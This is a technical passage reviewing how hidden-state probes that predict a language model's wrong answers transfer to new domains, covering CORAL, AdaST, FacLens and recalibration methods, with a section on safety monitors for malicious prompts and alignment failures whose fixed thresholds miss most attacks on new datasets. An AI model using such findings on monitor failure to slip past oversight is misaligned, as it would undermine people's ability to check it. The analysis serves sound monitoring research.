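Domain-adversarial training has a more basic problem when datasets have different error rates. In tests by Jafar and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B answered 6.2% of MedRedQA questions and 71.5% of OpenMedQA questions incorrectly. An accurate probe would therefore predict far more errors on OpenMedQA. Because a discriminator could use this difference to tell the datasets apart, the adversarial objective penalizes the probe's accurate predictions.

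If the adversary succeeds completely, the probe warns about the same share q of questions in both datasets. The model answers 6.2% of MedRedQA questions and 71.5% of OpenMedQA questions incorrectly, so the probe must misjudge at least |q − 0.062| of the MedRedQA questions and |q − 0.715| of the OpenMedQA questions. These shares add up to at least 0.653, so the probe's average error rate across the two datasets is at least about 33%, however informative the hidden states are. Always predicting a right answer on MedRedQA and a wrong one on OpenMedQA would give an average error rate of only 17%.

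If the trained features shift all of OpenMedQA's scores down by the same amount, the ranking within each dataset can stay intact. But the features can also keep the discriminator from telling the datasets apart by losing some of the error signal, and a strong adversary makes that more likely. Luo and colleagues built both datasets with the same share of prompts that lacked the needed information, so unequal rates probably don't explain the failure in their experiment.

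IRM has a related difficulty. Suppose the hidden states behind right answers look the same in both medical datasets, and so do those behind wrong answers. Errors are so much more common in OpenMedQA that the odds of a given hidden state leading to a wrong answer are still about 38 times higher there. No single formula for the probability of an error can then fit both datasets, even though the same ranking works well in each.

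The problem with V-REx and worst-group training is that some datasets have higher losses for reasons unrelated to misleading cues. A probe that always predicted the dataset's error rate would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.23 on MedRedQA and 0.60 on OpenMedQA. Jafar and colleagues removed this difference by balancing right and wrong answers within each dataset, so that an uninformative probe has a loss of 0.69 on all of them. But balancing doesn't make errors equally predictable. Probes trained and tested on the same medical dataset scored from 0.419 to 0.846.

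V-REx can respond to such differences by making the probe worse on the easy datasets. The weight that each of M datasets gets during a training step is

(1 + 2β · (L_e − average loss)) / M

With losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 and β at 10, the weights are −1, −0.33 and 2.33. A negative weight means the step pushes toward a higher loss on that dataset. If the third dataset is hard only because its labels are noisy, the probe loses useful signal from the first two and gains nothing.

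Comparing domains separately among right answers and among wrong ones partly fixes adversarial training, because the discriminator can no longer identify a dataset by its error rate. This requires graded answers from every domain compared, so a developer with only unlabeled target prompts can't include the target domain. Sampling every source dataset to the same error rate is simpler, but it discards data when errors are scarce.

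### Removing the question from the answer

Question-answer orthogonal decomposition is a way to seek the same invariance without an adversary or a variance penalty. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, assume that much of what changes between domains lies along the direction of the question's hidden state, so they remove that direction from the answer's hidden state. Their probe uses the answer, so its results are only indirect evidence about probes that run before the model answers.

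At each layer, they take the hidden state h_Q at the last token of the question and h_A at the last token of the answer, then compute

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) · h_Q

If h_Q is (1, 1) and h_A is (3, 1), the fraction is 4/2, or 2, and v is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). The vector v is always perpendicular to h_Q. Yao and colleagues then select the layers and coordinates that best separate right from wrong answers and train a small neural network on them.

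They trained on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions together and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The second column of the table gives the best of three earlier probes for each model, and the last column is the target-trained reference.

| AUROC on BioASQ | Best earlier probe | Question direction removed | Same, plus question features | Direction removed, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
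| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.585 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.661 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

The transferred probes came within 0.025 of the probes trained on BioASQ and beat the best earlier probe by 0.11 to 0.19. Yao and colleagues report a gain of "up to 21%", but that is over one particular earlier probe. Adding the question's features back gave the best scores when training and test questions came from the same dataset, but hurt transfer for all four models. These results come from one random seed and one target dataset.

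Controls on the two Qwen models, all using the same feature-selection method, help show how much the projection contributed.

| Features, AUROC on BioASQ | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Answer with a random direction removed | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Question and answer, no projection | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer with the question direction removed | 0.767 | 0.775 |

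Removing the question direction seems to help. It improved on the plain answer features by 0.106 and 0.052, while removing a random direction made little difference. But part of the gain over earlier work came from the plain answer features themselves, which already beat the best earlier probe by 0.076 and 0.062. On the larger model, using the question and answer together without removing any direction came within 0.014 of the full method.

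The question-only row is the most relevant to pre-generation probes because the probe uses no answer features. It still reached 0.711 and 0.730 on a new domain.

The projection removes the part of the answer's hidden state, h_A, that lies along the question's hidden state, h_Q. It can't run before generation, because only h_Q is available then. Substituting h_Q for h_A doesn't work either, since h_Q − (h_Q · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) · h_Q is always 0.

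## Can examples from the new domain improve the ranking?

Examples from the new domain can help, but the gains for pre-generation probes have been small or uncertain. Aligning the source data with about 100 unlabeled target prompts raised the average AUROC on medical questions from 0.657 to 0.691, but almost all of that gain came from one dataset. The same method slightly lowered the average AUROC on reading comprehension. Adding 50 labeled target questions to a pooled medical probe raised its AUROC from 0.619 to 0.641, while random feature reduction reached 0.678 without target data. Probes that read a finished answer benefit more from a few labels, partly because each labeled question gives them several hidden states.

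### CORAL: matching covariances with unlabeled prompts

A developer can often collect a hundred prompts from a new hospital portal long before anyone grades the answers. The prompts don't show which answers will be wrong, but they do show how hidden states vary in the new domain. Correlation alignment (CORAL) uses this information by multiplying the source features by

A = C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2)

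where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. The left factor removes the source's variances and correlations, and the right factor puts in the target's. The developer then trains the probe on the transformed source features, with the original source labels, and applies it to unchanged target features.

Suppose there are two features. In the source, they have variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. In the target, both have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. Then C_S^(−1/2) has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and C_T^(1/2) has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Here is what happens to two source examples, measured from the source average:

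| Source example | After the left factor | After both factors |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The features rise and fall together in the target, so CORAL stretches the example where they agree and leaves the other one smaller.

A probe trained on the stretched data needs less weight along the stretched direction, so CORAL tends to reduce the influence of directions that vary more in the target than in the source. That helps if the extra variation comes from topic or style but hurts if it comes from the error signal, and you can't tell which from unlabeled prompts. A different error rate alone changes the covariance, because the gap between right and wrong answers adds the most variance when both are equally common.

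### CORAL on medical questions and reading comprehension

Jafar and colleagues set aside 97 to 99 prompts from each target dataset for this purpose and kept them out of the test set. The aligned and unaligned probes used the same 250 coordinates and penalty, so the unaligned probe is a matched control.

| Group and selection rule | AUROC without CORAL | AUROC with CORAL | Difference (95% interval) |
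|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, pooled F | 0.657 | 0.691 | +0.035 (0.007 to 0.063) |
| Medicine, stable F | 0.689 | 0.697 | +0.008 (−0.019 to 0.034) |
| Reading comprehension, pooled F | 0.807 | 0.793 | −0.014 (−0.029 to 0.001) |
| Reading comprehension, stable F | 0.780 | 0.768 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.004) |

Only the first row shows a clear gain, and MedRedQA accounts for nearly all of it. AUROC there rose from 0.539 to 0.819, but the test set has only 8 errors. Without MedRedQA, the average gain for pooled F is 0.004, and the small gain for stable F becomes a loss of 0.016. On AfriMed-QA, which has 35 errors, AUROC fell by 0.081 and average precision fell from 0.698 to 0.498.

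Average precision over all nine medical datasets also fell slightly with CORAL under both selection rules, from 0.440 to 0.427 for pooled F and from 0.423 to 0.410 for stable F. So even where CORAL improved the ranking overall, it didn't improve the top of the list, which matters most to someone who can review only a few answers. Early stopping, which used no target prompts, matched the AUROC of pooled F with CORAL.

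In an earlier exploratory run, a weak baseline made alignment look better than it was. Jafar and colleagues fitted CORAL to the test prompts, using all 2,560 coordinates and fixing the regularization setting C at 1.0. Average medical AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.613. But the ordinary pooled probe, with its penalty tuned on source data, reached 0.627 without alignment. In reading comprehension, aligning 250 principal components to the test prompts lowered AUROC from 0.778 to 0.725.

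The small batch may be part of the problem. A set of 97 prompts can vary along at most 96 directions, so it gives no information about variance in more than half of a 250-dimensional space. CORAL normally adds a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, but this doesn't supply the missing information. A few thousand unlabeled prompts would give a much better estimate and take little compute, since the model wouldn't have to generate answers.

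CORAL didn't improve transfer to a new kind of task either. With all coordinates, the average AUROC fell from 0.500 to 0.460 for transfer from medicine to reading comprehension, and from 0.489 to 0.476 in the other direction.

### FacLens: moving a probe to another model

Unlabeled data worked better in an earlier study where the questions stayed the same and the language model changed, so that each model counts as a domain. *FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained pre-generation probes to predict whether a model would fail to give the right fact. The study used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets (PopQA, Entity Questions and Natural Questions).

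Labeling takes the most work in supporting a new model, because the model has to answer every training question and someone has to grade the answers. Wang and colleagues label only one model's answers. They run the new model on the same questions without generating answers, and store its middle-layer hidden states at the end of each prompt.

A small neural network turns each hidden state into a feature vector z, and a linear classifier predicts the outcome from z. Training minimizes

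L = L_source + MMD²(Z_S, Z_T)

where L_source is the cross-entropy loss on the labeled model, and Z_S and Z_T are the feature vectors from the labeled and the new model. The second term is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of distance that Jafar and colleagues tried to use for predicting transfer loss. Wang and colleagues got better results with a linear kernel than with a Gaussian one. With a linear kernel, the term is simply the squared distance between the two average feature vectors:

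MMD² = ‖ mean(z_S) − mean(z_T) ‖²

If the averages were (1, 2) and (1, 4), the penalty would be 4. The network has to bring the averages together while still predicting the first model's errors.

They train in batches of 64. If one model's 64 questions were about films and the other's were about geography, the penalty would mostly measure the difference between the two topics. They therefore use the same questions for both models in every batch. This improved transfer noticeably, especially on Natural Questions, whose questions are the most varied.

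Wang and colleagues found that probes moved to another model performed poorly without adaptation, but most worked well after it. Probes transferred better between models of similar size. An extra linear layer made transfer possible between models whose hidden states have different lengths.

The method assumes that features mean the same thing in both domains. Wang and colleagues checked this by training one probe on the labeled data of all four models, and it did about as well on each model as that model's own probe. The assumption is plausible when models answer identical questions under one grading rule. It would probably fail between trivia and medicine, because probes trained on different datasets often point in different directions. A new dataset also has no matching questions to pair in a batch. So although FacLens tests pre-generation probes directly, it gives only indirect evidence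 about new question domains.

### Adding a few labeled questions

A developer who has labeled questions from the target domain can add them to the source data and retrain the probe. Jafar and colleagues tried this in medicine with 1 to 50 labeled questions from each target dataset, and averaged the results over five random draws. They kept all 2,560 coordinates and fixed C at 0.01.

| Labeled target questions | Medical AUROC |
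|---|---|
| 0 | 0.619 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.604 to 0.615 |
| 20 | 0.627 |
| 50 | 0.641 |

The starting point is lower than the usual 0.627 for pooled probes because this experiment left the source validation questions out of the final training set.

Adding only a few target labels made the ranking worse, and the weighting is a likely reason. Jafar and colleagues gave the target questions as much total weight as all the source questions together. With one target label, that question counted as much as about 2,600 source questions, and with ten, each counted as much as about 260. Such a small sample may also contain no wrong answers. At MedRedQA's error rate of about 6%, this would happen in roughly half of random samples of ten questions.

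Fifty target labels brought a modest improvement, but even keeping 250 random coordinates did better without any. In reading comprehension, too, probes with 10, 20 and 50 target labels reached 0.772, 0.780 and 0.783, while pooled F reached 0.807 without any. The three scores with target labels also come from averaging the predictions of five probes, which may explain some of their lead over the ordinary pooled probe at 0.763.

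Target labels might still help a probe with fewer features. Jafar and colleagues added labels only to the full-size probe, so these comparisons don't show whether 50 labels would improve a probe with 250 coordinates. A smaller weight on the target questions might also avoid the initial drop.

### Why 25 to 50 labels are enough in some studies

Cho and colleagues also report strong probes from equally small samples. They scored TruthfulQA answers by their distance to the average right answer and the average wrong one. On GPT-2, this reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. They describe the 25-label result as 90% of the full-data value, but because guessing already scores 0.5, it is a little over 70% of the full-data improvement over guessing.

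*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction from about 50 questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by averaging the difference between the hidden state of the right answer and those of the wrong answers. Choosing the option furthest along that direction was 10 to 22 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Using 100 questions instead of 50 brought no improvement. The method also used further labeled questions to choose the layer, so it needed more than 50 in total.

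Both results come from answer-conditioned probes tested on the dataset that supplied the labels. These probes get much more data from each question. Fifty ARC-Challenge questions, each with one right and three wrong answers, give 200 hidden states, 150 of them from wrong answers. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so differences in topic largely cancel out. A pre-generation probe gets only 50 hidden states from 50 questions. At the error rates of the medical datasets, between 3 and 36 of these would precede a wrong answer, and each would concern a different topic.

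Even when a small labeled set is enough to learn a direction for one dataset, that direction may not work on another. Armstrong and colleagues' ARC-Challenge direction beat the probability method by 6 to 20 points on related subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU, but it failed on TruthfulQA.

For pre-generation probes, the closest figure is the 160 trivia questions that were enough for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, about three times as many.

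### AdaST: weighting source probes for each target

A few labels may help more if they are used only to choose which existing probes to trust. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdaST. Its probes read the last token of a generated answer, so the results are indirect evidence for probing before the answer.

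1. **Collect answers.** Li and colleagues write two paraphrases of every question and sample five answers to each version. One labeled question thus gives 15 graded answers.
2. **Train one detector per dataset.** For each question with both right and wrong answers, they subtract the average wrong hidden state from the average right one. They find the main directions along which these differences vary, and fit a logistic regression in that smaller space.
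3. **Score the target fairly.** They split the labeled target questions into three parts. A target detector trained on two parts scores the third, so it never scores its own training questions. The source detectors score all of them.
4. **Learn the weights.** A second logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the target labels from these scores. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

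The final score is

f(h) = b + Σ w_s · ψ_s(h)

where ψ_s is the standardized score from detector s, w_s is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose the TriviaQA detector has a weight of 0.5, the Natural Questions detector 0.3 and the target detector 0.2. If they give an answer scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is 0.57.

Li and colleagues also choose the layer without target labels. They fit a difference-of-means direction to 70% of each source dataset, score it on the other 30%, and take the layer with the best average.

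AdaST was tested on six question-answering datasets, with each in turn as the target and the other five as sources. The table shows average AUROC with 25 labeled target questions. SinkProbe, which uses patterns in the model's attention, is the strongest of the earlier detectors in the comparison.

| Model | SinkProbe | Target labels only | AdaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.786 |
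| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.825 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.796 |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.742 | 0.810 |

The source detectors raised the average by 0.068 and improved results for every model and every target dataset. On a second task, judging single steps in math solutions, the gain was 0.084. The domains in that task are all branches of competition mathematics, so the shift between them is mild.

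AdaST's advantage over the target-only detector shrinks as the number of labeled questions grows. On TriviaQA, it was 0.043 with 25 labeled questions, 0.020 with 100, and 0.001 with the full training set. With more labels, the learned weights also shift from the source detectors to the target detector.

The size of the gain also depends on the detector. When Li and colleagues combined SinkProbe detectors in the same way, AUROC rose by only 0.016 on average. Some of the larger gain may therefore reflect how weak the default detector is when trained on only 25 questions.

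The comparison with target labels alone shows that source data help, but not whether learning the weights helps. With 25 labels, most of the weight goes to the five source detectors, and a plain average of them might do nearly as well without any target labels. A comparison with that average would isolate the effect of learning the weights.

A pre-generation version would need a different step 2. All answers sampled from one prompt share the same hidden state at the end of that prompt, so there are no separate right and wrong states to subtract. Paraphrasing the prompt changes the hidden state, but the difference would be usable only when the model answers some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. The weighting in steps 3 and 4 would work unchanged with ordinary pre-generation probes.

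### Pretrained probes or new labels

Srey and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on existing benchmarks can replace one trained on new labels. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 graded answers from seven benchmarks, then tested them on factual claims in biographies that the models had written. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on 256 labeled claims from those biographies. All the probes use the generated text, so these results are also only indirect evidence about probes that predict behavior before the model answers.

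The two inputs in the table are the hidden state at the last answer token and internal variance, the three-number summary that worked well across formats. The last column instead uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no training.

| AUROC on biographies | Hidden state, benchmarks | Hidden state, 256 claims | Internal variance, benchmarks | Internal variance, 256 claims | Entropy |
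|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.549 | 0.782 | 0.673 | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.558 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.756 |

For raw hidden states, the new labels made a large difference. The benchmark probes were barely better than guessing, even with 27 times as much training data. For internal variance, the labels hardly mattered, except on Qwen3-8B. But pretraining on benchmarks added little, because entropy, one of the three numbers in internal variance, needs no training and by itself came within 0.02 of the pretrained probes on every model.

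On Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues also trained the hidden-state probe on different numbers of labeled biography claims. It scored 0.648 with 64 claims, 0.724 with 128 and 0.782 with 256. Their best pretrained option for biographies, an average of three internal-variance probes from different question formats, scored 0.738, so the probe trained on biographies overtook it somewhere between 128 and 256 labels.

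The biography labels were less useful for other domains. Srey and colleagues applied the same probes to eight other sets of generated texts, on subjects such as books, cities and films. On Qwen3-8B, the internal-variance probe trained on biographies averaged 0.641, compared with 0.681 for the one trained on benchmarks. On Gemma and Llama, the two averages were within 0.01 of each other. Entropy again did about as well as the pretrained probes or slightly better on all three models.

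### What to expect with 0, 50 or 500 target labels

Without labels, a developer working with a new dataset of a familiar kind can still pool several sources and reduce the features. The averages from Jafar and colleagues suggest this would give an AUROC of about 0.69 in medicine and 0.80 in reading comprehension. With stable F, AUROC on individual medical datasets ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. CORAL could raise or lower the result, and the developer can't tell without labels whether the new dataset will behave like MedRedQA or AfriMed-QA.

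Retraining a full-size probe with 50 extra questions will probably add about 0.02 to its AUROC. Learning weights for a few source probes looks more promising, because the 50 labels are then used to fit perhaps nine numbers instead of 2,560, but nobody has tested this on probes that run before the model answers. The labels could also serve as a rough test set. If 27% of the answers are wrong and the true AUROC is 0.69, the 95% margin of error with 50 questions is about ±0.17. That is precise enough to detect a probe that ranks answers backwards, but not to choose between two reasonable training methods. A small labeled set may improve the predicted probabilities more than the ranking.

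**With 500 labels**, a probe trained only on the target domain becomes a real alternative. Jafar and colleagues trained such probes for reference, using about 420 labeled questions each. On average, these scored 0.637 in medicine and 0.759 in reading comprehension, while pooled probes with 250 coordinates scored 0.689 and 0.807. However, the reference probes kept all 2,560 coordinates, about six for every training question, so they would probably improve with fewer features too. On MedQuAD, a probe trained on the dataset's own questions scored 0.837, while the best pooled probe scored 0.789. A developer with 500 labels can hold some back to compare both kinds of probe, although even 500 test questions would leave a margin of error of about 0.055.

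Labels from the new domain help most when it involves a different kind of task, because transferred probes have done little better than guessing in such cases.

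## Can recalibration on target data repair the probabilities and thresholds?

Recalibration can often repair both the probabilities and the thresholds with a small number of labeled target questions, as long as the probe still ranks those questions well. In related tests, samples of 8 videos, 10 items or 16 answers brought large improvements, but none of those tests used a probe that predicts correctness before the model answers. Recalibration can't improve the ranking. That requires adaptation, such as retraining on target labels.

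### Good rankings with bad probabilities

If something about the new domain, such as the style of its prompts, raises a linear probe's weighted sum equally for every question, the questions keep the same ranking but every probability goes up. If the sum rises by 3, a question that would have received a probability of 0.10 gets 0.69, and one that would have received 0.30 gets 0.90. A monitor that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag both. A drop in the sum could make it flag almost nothing.

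*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance probe across 20 domains and found that its ranking transferred more reliably than its threshold. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 when the probe moved to another domain. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave about 7% in a typical other domain, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. These results are only indirect evidence about correctness probes.

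David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) report more extreme failures in *Latent Undertow*. Their probes predict whether a user's prompt is malicious, not how the model will respond, so this evidence is also indirect. They ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 29 public datasets with a fixed flagging threshold of 0.5. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on random splits of the combined data. On left-out datasets, the average AUROCs for five probe designs ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

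Accuracy at the fixed threshold was sometimes far worse. APIGen-MT contains only harmless conversations about using tools, and all five probes flagged more than 97% of them. On AgentDojo, where 99% of the prompts are malicious, the linear probe was only 21.7% accurate, so it missed most of the attacks. AUROC can only be computed on datasets with both harmless and malicious prompts, and only seven of the 29 have both. We therefore can't tell whether the probes would still rank malicious prompts above harmless ones in APIGen-MT's domain.

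The seven mixed datasets suggest that scores shift between datasets. Suppose a probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.8 in dataset A, and 0.3 and 0.2 in dataset B. The AUROC is 1.0 in each dataset but 0.75 when we rank all four prompts together, because B's malicious prompt scores below A's harmless one. David and colleagues saw the same kind of gap. Their attention-based probe averaged 0.918 on separate datasets but scored 0.810 on the combined predictions, and one neural network fell from 0.844 to 0.747. Large datasets count for more in the combined score, which may explain part of the gap.

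### Calibration error and the Brier score

A probe is well calibrated if, among the questions to which it gives an error probability of 0.8, the model gets about 80% wrong. Calibration error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the actual error rate at that prediction:

calibration error = E | P(wrong | p) − p |

Researchers group questions with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with its error rate. The result depends on how they choose the groups and is noisy in small samples.

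The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome:

Brier = average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one

Lower is better for both. Suppose a probe predicts a 0.2 probability of error on each of 60 questions and 0.7 on each of another 40. The model gets 30 of the first group and 36 of the second wrong, so the actual error rates are 0.5 and 0.9.

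| Predictions for the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 (original) | 0.26 | 0.256 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.186 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 for every question | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to review. The Brier score penalizes that loss of information, so it is the better of the two measures to use alone.

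Comparing the average prediction with the actual error rate is also a quick check for bad calibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the two. In the example, the original predictions average 0.40 and the error rate is 0.66, so the calibration error must be at least 0.26. A small difference doesn't prove good calibration, because predictions that are too high for some questions and too low for others can cancel out.

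Calibration can get much worse even when the ranking stays accurate. After Platt scaling, the compliance detector had a calibration error of 0.023 on its own domain and 0.156 on others. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), calibration also varied between test datasets, and the probes mostly underestimated the stakes.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on the log-odds of the prediction, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which for a logistic regression probe is just the weighted sum before conversion to a probability. Temperature scaling divides it by one positive number:

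p_new = σ( logit(p) / T )

With T = 2, temperature scaling changes a prediction of 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.1 to 0.25. A T above 1 makes predictions less extreme, but 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T. Temperature scaling therefore changes no decisions if the threshold is 0.5, and it can't undo a shift that moved every score in the same direction.

Platt scaling can undo such a shift because it adds a constant:

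p_new = σ( a · logit(p) + b )

In both cases, a developer chooses the parameters that minimize the cross-entropy loss on labeled questions.

Neither method changes the ranking, as long as a is positive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a strictly increasing function g keeps that order because g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits an increasing step function, can change AUROC slightly because it gives the same value to questions that had different scores.

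Recalibration can still change which questions a monitor flags. If a missed error is five times as bad as an unnecessary review, it makes sense to review every question with an error probability above about 0.2, but only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

### Correcting for a different error rate

If only the error rate changes between two datasets, the correction is simple, even for a range as wide as the 6.2% to 71.5% in the medical data of Jafar and colleagues. With π_S as the source error rate and π_T as the target error rate,

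p_new / (1 − p_new) = p / (1 − p) × [ π_T / (1 − π_T) ] / [ π_S / (1 − π_S) ]

For example, suppose the error rate is 27% in the source, close to the average over the nine datasets, and 71.5% in the target. The odds of an error are 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 in the source and 0.715/0.285 = 2.51 in the target, so all odds rise by a factor of 6.8. A prediction of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which become 4.5 after multiplying by 6.8, or a probability of about 0.82.

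A developer can move the threshold instead of correcting every prediction. The last column gives the cutoff on the uncorrected scores that corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.5.

| Target error rate | A prediction of 0.40 becomes | Equivalent cutoff on the old scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 27% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 71.5% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

This is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1 and the intercept b equal to the logarithm of the factor, here 1.9. It allows the proportion of right answers to differ between domains but assumes that hidden states before right answers have the same distribution in both, as do those before wrong answers. That is a strong assumption when the source is a patient forum and the target is an exam.

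The formula also needs an adjustment if training used class weights. Balanced weights make right and wrong answers count equally in total, so the probe learns probabilities as if half of all answers were wrong. The source rate in the formula should then be 50%, whatever the real rate was. The question that received 0.40 from an unweighted probe would get about 0.64 from a balanced one, and the correction from 50% to 71.5% again gives 0.82. Using the real rate of 27% would correct for the source rate twice and give 0.92.

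Jafar and colleagues trained with balanced weights, so their raw probabilities should be too high on most of their datasets. They didn't test this correction, but in an exploratory run they tried a distance-based calibration method. It lowered the average Brier score from 0.238 to 0.204, with improvements on eight of the nine datasets. AUROC also rose, from 0.576 to 0.618, so the method did more than rescale the scores.

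The result is still poor. Without a probe, predicting the average error rate of the other eight datasets for every question would score about 0.211, which is almost as good, and predicting each dataset's own error rate would score about 0.150. For probes that rank as weakly as these, knowing the target's error rate helps more than reading the hidden states.

### Estimating the target's error rate

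The most direct way to learn the error rate is to grade some answers. If the true rate is 71.5%, an estimate from 50 random questions will usually fall between 59% and 84%. The corrected value for a prediction of 0.40 would then range from 0.72 to 0.90, which is far better than leaving it uncorrected.

Other methods need no labels. One starts with a guess at the target's error rate, corrects the predictions, takes their average as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab tested this on confidence scores that language models gave when judging other models' answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes. In simulated data where only the error rate changed, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while correcting with the true rate lowered it to 0.173. Between real domains, the method made the scores worse than no recalibration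 in 49% of cases.

No method can guarantee good calibration without target labels or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this using two domains whose unlabeled prompts look identical but whose error rates are 25% and 75%. Any method without target labels must give the same prediction in both, so it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### How many target labels does it take?

Afrin and Shihab also ran the most extensive test with small samples. They had eight language models rate answers in eight domains, including math, code, trivia-style questions and summaries, with 40 answers per domain. For each pair of domains, they fitted scaling methods on either the source domain or 16 labeled answers from the target domain, then tested them on the other 24 target answers.

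| Method | Target labels | Average Brier score | Cases that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling on the source | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on all seven other domains | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the target | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the target | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

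Temperature scaling on 16 target labels did best. But always predicting 50% would score 0.250, so most of the improvement came from making very overconfident scores less extreme. These models' scores also ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.611, which limited how much recalibration could help.

Target labels made a clearer difference for four stronger judge models. Fitting Platt scaling on source data raised their average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while fitting it on 16 target labels lowered the score to 0.181.

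A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Under one rule, Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains lowered many scores below that threshold, and the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) comes closest to testing a pre-generation probe. Its probes read the last prompt token of models that answer questions about videos. They predict whether the video so far contains the evidence needed to answer, rather than whether the answer will be right. A probe trained without footage from a group of benchmarks still ranked examples from that group with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.76.

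On an external benchmark, however, the old threshold labeled 99.28% of cases "ready", and only 13.8% of the probe's decisions were correct. A threshold chosen on the new data stopped the false alarms and raised accuracy to 86.8%. But since the old threshold labeled nearly every case "ready" and was right only 13.8% of the time, only about 14% of cases must have been ready. Labeling every case "not ready" would therefore have been about 86% accurate, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the probe became useful.

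Ben-Ami and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold from eight labeled videos. This closed 92.7% of the gap where the share of ready cases had changed, but did slight harm where it hadn't. Most videos in the study supply several prompts, so eight videos can provide many more than eight labels.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that ten labeled items closed most of the gap to the best possible threshold for a detector of AI alignment failures. The detector is a trained model rather than a hidden-state probe. Much of the gain came from four benchmarks where it ranked cases very well (AUROC 0.963) but flagged too few of them at a threshold of 0.5. Even thresholds fitted by cross-validation failed on 10 of 31 benchmarks, some of which had so few negative cases that flagging everything was hard to beat.

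For a pre-generation probe, a sensible first step would be to keep a at 1 and fit only b. Adjusting b can correct both a uniform shift in scores and a change in the error rate, and fitting it alone takes less data than fitting a and b together. Nobody has tested this on correctness probes across question datasets. Ten or 16 labels may be too few when errors are rare, because if the sample contains no wrong answers, an unpenalized fit would push every error probability toward 0.

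### Setting a threshold by rank

A developer who can review a fixed share of questions doesn't need calibrated probabilities. To review 10%, the developer can score unlabeled target prompts and set the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. A uniform shift in the scores then doesn't change which questions are reviewed. This method controls how many questions are reviewed, but not how many errors remain. On a dataset where 71.5% of answers are wrong, reviewing 10% would miss most of the errors.

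*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way for a probe that reads hidden states while the model writes and stops answers that will probably be wrong. This probe sees part of the answer, so the results are indirect evidence about probes that run before the answer. When the researchers chose a threshold on one half of a test set and applied it to the other half, the share of stopped answers was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

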